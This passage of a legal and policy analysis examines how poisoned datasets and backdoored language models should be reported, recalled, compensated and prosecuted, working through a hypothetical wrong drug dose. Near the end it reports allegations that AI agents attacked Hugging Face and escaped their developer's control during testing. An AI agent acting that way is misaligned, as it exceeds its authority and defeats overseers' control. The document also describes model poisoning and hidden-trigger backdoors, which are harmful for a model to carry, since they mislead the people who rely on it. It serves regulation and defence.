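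Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure. They argue that a report should provide the information needed to judge how dangerous an event was, so the law shouldn't require the developer to make that judgment before reporting. They accept that a broader duty would produce more reports, and propose limiting the extra work with short initial notices, longer deadlines for less urgent events and permission to combine reports. This approach suits upstream attacks because it may take months to establish who altered a file and why.

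### Why a regulator's file does not warn anyone

A report to a regulator helps a downstream company only if somebody passes it on. Article 73 requires national regulators to notify the Commission immediately, but it doesn't require anybody to notify other developers. The Code requires signatories to tell downstream companies how to report incidents to them, but it has no matching channel for passing information down to those companies.

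The reports may also lack facts other companies need. Reports under the Code cover the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and, later, a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. They do not have to include the hash of a dataset or a list of models trained on it, so a developer could file a complete report about a wrong dose without naming the research group's dataset.

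Some EU rules require companies to warn their customers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident and what they can do about it. The NIS2 Directive places a similar duty on cloud providers and other covered organisations. Once Article 20 of the AI Act applies, a provider whose high-risk system breaks the Act's rules will have to fix, disable, withdraw or recall the system and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

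All of these warnings go from a supplier to its own customers. In the pharmacists' example, the maker of the hospital chatbot would have to tell hospitals, but not the pharmacy or the nursing students' app, which have the same fault because they use the same base model. Only the base model's developer can tell all three.

### What customers must find out for themselves

A supplier can report what happened in its own systems, but its customers still have to investigate theirs, as Sharma argued after the TanStack attack. A deployer investigating its systems needs to know which versions it used and when, which systems could reach them, and which credentials those systems stored. If the supplier provided a model, the deployer also needs a record of the answers people received to find the affected patients. It needs the supplier to provide the hashes of the bad files, the dates they were available,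 and an account of what the supplier ruled out and how. A contract can require the supplier to hand these over within a few days of discovering an attack.

The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short, because CrowdSec learned of the misuse of a stolen token four months after the TanStack attack, and a backdoor could stay hidden for much longer. Keeping every answer for years would create a privacy problem, but a deployer could keep the version history indefinitely and the full answers for a shorter time.

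Sharma's argument is strongest for malicious software, which a competent security team can look for. A hospital cannot search a model's weights for a backdoor, and it doesn't have the weights if it uses the model over the internet. It can establish that it used the compromised version, but only the supplier can find out what that version does. Drafters should therefore not let the supplier disclose less because the customer has a duty to investigate.

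### What a working warning system needs

Software already has a way to warn users whom a package's maintainer doesn't know. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number and records which versions are affected. The TanStack attack, for example, is CVE-2026-45321. Automated tools compare these records with the packages in a company's programs and alert the company to any match.

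The CVE list was designed for flaws in software and hardware, so it fits models and datasets poorly. A false sentence that a model learned from a web page is not a coding error or a fault in a numbered version. Even if the list accepted such an entry, few companies could check their products for the problem. A comparable system for AI would need an identifier for every published model and dataset, a way to find the models and datasets derived from them, a way to notify affected companies, and protection for people who report early.

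The identifier should be the hash of the signed release or, for a dataset, of the whole published version. A name is not enough, because owners update models under the same name. Unit 42 also showed that strangers have been able to take over abandoned names.

Models derived from a compromised model have different hashes from the original, so finding them depends on AI bills of materials that list every ancestor. Searching these would miss companies that kept no record, so a public notice is also necessary. The notice should describe the fault well enough that a company unsure where its model came from can test for it.

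The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan did not require anybody to report to the centre or set a date for it to open. Similar centres in other industries mostly serve their members, so banks and large hospital groups would probably receive warnings first. A start-up that makes a revision app is unlikely to join, so it would need a free public feed or a warning from the hub where it downloaded the model.

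Governments may also need permission to pass on what they learn. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing information from developers' assessments of their internal AI use, and they want governments to be able to alert vulnerable companies. Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold a short warning, because a downstream company needs the hash and the symptoms, not the developer's training method.

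People are more likely to report early if the report cannot easily be turned against them. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by letting anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability or near miss without the report in itself increasing their liability. A rule for models and datasets could adopt that wording. It should protect the report but not the conduct behind it, or a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting it.

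Publishing a backdoor's trigger would let anybody use it, so the first public notice should identify the model but leave out the trigger, which should go privately to developers who need to test for it. A hub's scanner could also wrongly flag thousands of clean models, so the duty to warn should begin only when someone has confirmed the fault by reproducing the behaviour or finding the altered data.

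A workable clause might read: "Anyone who publishes a model or dataset for others to build on, and confirms an alteration or hidden behaviour that could cause serious harm, shall notify its host, a public register and all known recipients within 72 hours." The clause does not require proof of an attack, since the developer in the pharmacists' example could not have told an attack from a mistake.

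### One poisoned dataset, day by day

Suppose the pharmacists' association discovers and announces that its page was wrong for nine days. The research group then checks its dataset and finds the altered copy. The timeline assumes that all the EU duties already adopted apply, that the base model is above the systemic-risk threshold, and that the hospital chatbot is a medical device. The right-hand column adds the 72-hour clause, a duty on hosts to pass on warnings within a day, and a requirement that developers be able to search their provenance records within five working days.

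| Day | Under the rules already adopted | With a duty to warn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The research group finds the altered page and corrects the next version | The same |
| 3 | It has no duty to tell anyone | It notifies the dataset's host and the register |
| 4 | The base model's developer knows nothing | The host labels the bad version and alerts the developer |
| 11 | No change | The developer has searched its records and warns the three product makers |
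| 12 | The products still give the wrong dose | The makers test for the wrong dose and block it |
| 40 | A child receives ten times the right dose and becomes seriously ill; the hospital tells the chatbot's maker | The chatbot no longer gives the wrong dose |
| 50 | The maker's report to the medical-device regulator is due | |
| 60 | The maker traces the fault to the base model and tells its developer | |
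| 75 | The developer's first report to the AI Office is due | |

Every company in the middle column obeys the law, but on day 75 the pharmacy and the makers of the revision app still have no right to a warning, and the AI Office has no specific duty to warn them.

The steps in the right-hand column depend partly on luck. The association has to notice the intrusion, and the research group has to check its dataset. The host can alert the developer only if it knows who downloaded the data, and many hosts allow anonymous downloads. A developer that obtained the dataset from another site would have to watch the register. But nobody has to search billions of documents for poisoning, because the association has already identified the page.

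### Withdrawing a model

Companies can be warned to stop relying on a model, but somebody must still decide whether it can stay in use. Under the Code, a signatory that no longer considers a model's systemic risks acceptable must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. As the Act defines these terms for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to take existing copies out of service.

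A developer does not always need to suspend a compromised model or retrain it from the start. If the only fault is that the model gives one wrong drug dose, the developer can block that answer, test related questions and correct the model in its next version. If the model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the developer has no specific answer to block and cannot tell whether a repair has worked. If such a model can run commands on customers' computers or advise on treatment, the developer should suspend it until it can switch to a clean version. A developer with no clean saved copy may have to retrain the model from the start.

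A legal test could let the developer keep the model in service only if it can describe the fault's limits and show by testing that its safeguards cover the fault within those limits. Switching off a model suddenly can also do harm, for example in a hospital that uses it at night, so the developer should offer an earlier version without the fault where it can.

Whoever repairs the model should first save an exact copy of it. Under Article 73, providers must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The same rule would be useful for hubs, which could stop ordinary downloads of a bad model but keep a copy for investigators.

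A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can replace a model for every customer in an afternoon. It cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights. It may not know who has them, the files keep working without any contact with the developer, and fine-tuned and compressed copies circulate under other names. The Code includes recall among a developer's options, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than ask people to stop using it.

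The software that loads models could make that request more effective. Before opening a file, it could compare the file's hash with a signed public list of withdrawn models, much as a web browser can check whether a website's certificate is still valid. The list would have to include known descendants of those models, and the check would not protect computers that are offline or users who switch it off. The list would also be an attractive target, because a false entry could disable a competitor's model in thousands of products. The loading software should therefore accept only entries signed by the model's developer or a regulator, and by default it should warn users and let them decide whether to open the file.

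## Liability, criminal law and enforcement across borders

Warnings and recalls come too late for people a poisoned model has already harmed. In principle the attacker should compensate them, but nobody may ever find out who planted a poisoned web page years earlier. In the European Union, a new law will usually make the company that sold the product pay for injuries. In the United States, the outcome depends much more on what the injured person can prove. Criminal law sometimes helps little, because poisoning a model doesn't always involve breaking into a computer system.

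### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products first marketed or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, now counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a cybersecurity weakness can be enough to make it defective.

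Under Article 13, a company's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party also helped cause the damage. gdpr.blog.hu's *Product liability cybersecurity vulnerability as defectiveness of a product* (2024) gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. In that case, the manufacturer owes full compensation even if the hacker is never caught.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, loss of private data, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work. A hospital could not recover the cost of replacing a poisoned chatbot, and a company whose coding assistant had written insecure software could not recover its losses.

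### A poisoned base model in a medical product

Suppose the chatbot for hospital doctors goes on sale in 2027 with a base model that learned the pharmacists' altered dose, and a child receives ten times the correct amount. The family would not have to prove that anyone poisoned the training data, because a medical product that recommends a tenfold overdose is unsafe whatever the cause. The doctor's failure to spot the mistake would not reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the doctor is also a third party.

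| Party | Can the family claim from it under the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's maker | Yes | It answers for its product and the components it builds in |
| Commercial developer of the base model | Yes, if the model made the chatbot defective | It manufactured a component |
| Volunteer who published the base model as free software | No | The Directive excludes non-commercial open-source software |
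| Research group and Common Crawl | Almost certainly not | Information is not a product |
| Pharmacists' association | No | Its web page is information |

The family can demand the full amount from either the chatbot's maker or the model's commercial developer. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too.

If a volunteer published the model, the chatbot's maker bears the loss alone. This gives companies a good reason to check free components. Free components can still be commercial, however, so a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service might be liable. It is also unclear whether a bare weights file with a restrictive licence counts as open-source software.

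The chatbot's maker might argue that a wrong dose is only information. In its 2021 *Krone-Verlag* judgment, decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the new law's explanatory recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers and hold them liable for harmful behaviour that a product was designed to be able to develop. But it will probably take another judgment to settle the boundary between a faulty system and false content.

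A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence would probably fail for the wrong dose, since a tester could have found it by asking about the medicine. It is much stronger for a backdoor with a secret trigger, because detectors work poorly on large language models. The defence may weaken as detectors improve, because the Directive also considers what people could discover while the manufacturer still controlled the product.

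Countries can limit or exclude this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. A patient harmed by the same hidden backdoor might therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

Discovering the fault creates a further risk for the manufacturer. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) notes that if an attack exploits a vulnerability the manufacturer could have patched, the missing update may itself be the basis for liability. The chatbot's maker would therefore be unwise to wait until its next scheduled release to correct the wrong dose.

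### Proof, and who ends up paying

Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. When the duty to resist poisoning in Article 15(5) of the AI Act takes effect, breaching it could make a patient's claim much easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

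The disclosure duty covers only evidence the defendant has. A developer that never recorded where its data came from has no provenance records to disclose, so a separate duty to keep them would make the liability rules work better.

Proof of poisoning matters most after the family has been paid, when the companies argue about who should bear the cost. The chatbot's maker can try to recover the money from the base model's developer, but it would have to show that the fault came from the base model rather than its own fine-tuning. The developer would find it even harder to recover money from the attacker. The loss tends to stay with whichever company cannot prove its case against the next.

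### How many countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). At least four of the 27 countries have now passed one. Austria is likely to miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

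The delays matter because an injured patient generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive. In a country that misses the deadline, judges should interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The patient may therefore have to argue about whether software is a product, which the Directive was supposed to settle.

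### Routes to compensation in the United States

A patient suing for negligence in the United States must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A court might use voluntary guidance, such as NIST's, as evidence of what reasonable care involves. The company could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. That defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and years of published poisoning experiments make it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable. Companies that lose only money face another obstacle, because courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses.

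Strict product liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. A wrong dose recommended by a poisoned model could count as either a design defect or an expressed idea. Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, pleads both negligence and strict liability (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). That lawsuit concerns harm from ChatGPT's conversations, but a ruling could also affect cases about model poisoning.

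State officials can also use consumer-protection law. If a company advertises careful checks on its training data but doesn't carry them out, officials can sue over the false promise without tracing any injury to a particular document. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August that it may have broken such laws in connection with the Hugging Face break-in.

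California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It calls the attack by OpenAI's agents "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents on more than 80 occasions during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

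OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

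Even if California wins, the case may not help much with poisoned models. When a California appeals court upheld public-nuisance liability against lead-paint manufacturers in 2017, it required proof that they had known about the danger. California alleges such knowledge here, but a developer that unwittingly released a poisoned model would not have it. Any civil penalties would go to the government, so a patient or downstream company would still need a separate claim.

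### Whether poisoning is a crime

The attacker broke into the pharmacists' website, which is a crime in most countries whether or not any model learned from the page. Using a stolen token to replace a model on a hub is also a crime in most countries. It is much less clear whether it is a crime to publish a false dose on one's own website and wait for a crawler to copy it.

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data". A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned web page is information and that the model trained on it is impaired. The defence could answer that the developer's own crawler requested the page and that the developer then chose to train on it.

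Other parts of the Act depend on unauthorised access, which the Supreme Court interpreted narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court held that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database. A corrupt data labeller could make the same argument, although the separate offence of causing damage might still apply.

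Ryan Calo and colleagues argue in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not clearly separate hacking from manipulating what a model learns or perceives. The paper first circulated in 2018, before large language models became popular. They think this uncertainty could discourage legitimate security research and give companies too little reason to make their systems resistant to such manipulation.

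British law may reach further. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised and intending to impair the reliability of data or the operation of a program. Recklessness about causing that impairment is enough, even without intent. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer, the High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary emails, but not to emails sent to disrupt the server.

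A prosecutor could similarly argue that a developer who uses a crawler consents to copying ordinary mistakes, but not pages planted to corrupt its model. However, Lennon sent his emails to a particular company, while someone who publishes a page may not know which developers will collect it. Applying the case to planted pages would extend it considerably.

### Artists who poison their own images

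Some people alter training data to protect their work. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists. It makes barely visible changes to an image that can teach an image generator a false association, such as that dogs look like cats. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a leading generator's output for a chosen word. The researchers said they wanted to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that developers would pay for licences instead.

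An artist who publishes work altered to make AI models trained on it fail meets the technical definition of data poisoning. But the artist is publishing their own work on their own site, perhaps with a notice telling AI companies not to copy it. EU copyright law generally lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining with such a notice. A developer that ignores it has a weak claim that the artist wronged it, although an innocent company that later uses the same dataset could also be harmed.

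A law against publishing anything intended to change a model's behaviour would make these artists criminals. It could also cover satire and people who write web pages hoping chatbots will recommend their business. An exemption for a person's own work would protect the artists, but it would also protect someone who wrote a false medical page to injure patients.

A better test is what the person wants the model to do to people. An offence could read: "A person commits an offence by supplying material for others to collect, intending that a model trained on it will cause death, injury or unauthorised access to a computer." This would cover the false dose and the backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's code, but not an artist who wants an image generator to draw dogs badly. Prosecutors would often struggle to prove intent, but requiring it is reasonable because it keeps ordinary publishing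 outside the offence.

### Four countries, one attack

Suppose the attacker is in Russia, the dataset's host is in the United States, the model's developer is in France and the injured patient is in Germany. German prosecutors open an investigation.

| Evidence | Where it is | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's record of the chatbot's answers | Germany | German prosecutors and courts |
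| The developer's training records | France | French authorities, acting on a European Investigation Order from Germany |
| The account that uploaded the dataset, and its login history | United States | A US court, after a request from Germany to the US Justice Department |
| The attacker's computer and messages | Russia | Only Russian authorities |

Obtaining evidence from another member state is fairly quick inside the EU. French authorities should normally decide whether to accept a European Investigation Order within 30 days and gather the evidence within another 90. Since August 2026, prosecutors have also been able to directly order many online service providers in other member states to produce users' data, normally within ten days. These orders suit a hosting site's account records but not a developer's own training records, because the developer does not store those for a user.

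The new EU orders also apply to US companies that offer services in the EU, but US law restricts what those companies can give foreign governments, with the strictest limits on the private contents of users' accounts. A formal request through the Justice Department avoids the conflict but can take many months, and the host may have deleted its logs by then.

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main cybercrime treaty, lets its members ask each other to preserve data quickly while a formal request is pending. Members also keep contact points open day and night. They include the United States and most of Europe, but not Russia or China. Russia proposed a separate United Nations treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Even if both countries joined, a treaty could not make an unwilling government investigate its own agents.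 Russia's constitution also forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

Uncertainty about whether poisoning is a crime makes it harder for countries to cooperate, because they often refuse to help investigate conduct that would be legal under their own law. This should not be a problem if the attacker broke into a website. But if the attacker only published false pages, a US court might find no offence and decline to order the host to hand anything over. An agreed definition of criminal poisoning would therefore be more useful than another network of contact points.

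The patient's civil claim needs less international help, because the chatbot's maker sells its product in Germany and a German court can order it to pay. But the Directive's disclosure rules cover the parties to the case, not outsiders such as the dataset's host. A US statute partly fills this gap by letting people involved in foreign lawsuits ask a federal court for evidence from someone in its district, though the court can refuse.

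### What contracts and insurance can do

Contracts can settle in advance who pays. *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, recommends that buyers' contracts require AI suppliers to keep models secure, give notice of updates and allow audits. Reed Smith advises companies to agree on who supplies security updates and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim. The hospital chatbot's maker could also ask the base model's developer for an indemnity, a promise to repay what the maker has to pay patients.

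None of this can reduce what a patient receives, because the Directive bars companies from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. However, a small software supplier can agree with its customer that the customer will not try to recover from it the compensation the customer pays to patients. This protects start-ups from ruinous claims, but it also means that a small developer with a badly poisoned model might pay nothing unless the patient sues it directly. A customer that agrees to this should therefore check the model with particular care.

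Insurance can spread the loss, but a company's existing policies may not cover it. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), written for German insurance brokers, warns that the new liability law may leave gaps in business policies. Brokers have a commercial interest in that warning, but Reed Smith also recommends checking product-liability, cyber and technology policies against the wider rules. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from some state-backed attacks. If nobody knows who poisoned a dataset, the insurer and the company may dispute whether a state was behind it.

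Insurers normally rely on most policyholders not having an accident at the same time, but one poisoned base model could injure the customers of hundreds of companies at once. An insurer could limit that risk by asking each company which base models it uses, and charging more or capping its cover when too many policyholders depend on the same one.

### Liability compared with rules made in advance

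Liability lets companies choose their own precautions. A developer that finds a cheaper way to screen data can use it without waiting for a regulator's approval, and a company that finds a problem early saves money. Liability also applies to companies that never signed a voluntary code.

Liability encourages developers to take precautions only if victims sue successfully. In a hypothetical example, a developer could spend €1 million on screening and records that would prevent €10 million of harm, for a net gain to society of €9 million. If victims recover compensation for only 5% of the harm, the developer expects to pay €500,000, so doing nothing is cheaper. The precautions would save the developer money only if victims recovered more than 10%.

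A low figure is realistic for many poisoned models. A patient may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and the Directive's presumptions help only people who know they have a claim. If a model is slightly biased in favour of one company's products, each customer loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A start-up may also have gone bankrupt by the time a victim sues. The Directive allows countries to compensate victims through special schemes in that case but does not require them to.

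Rules made in advance apply even if nobody notices an injury. They suit precautions that are inexpensive and known to work, such as signing files and keeping provenance records. Liability suits questions for which nobody can yet write a good rule, such as how hard a developer should look for a hidden backdoor. For these, legislators could create a presumption of defect that a developer may rebut only if it kept the required records. A company then could not improve its position in court by knowing less about its own data.
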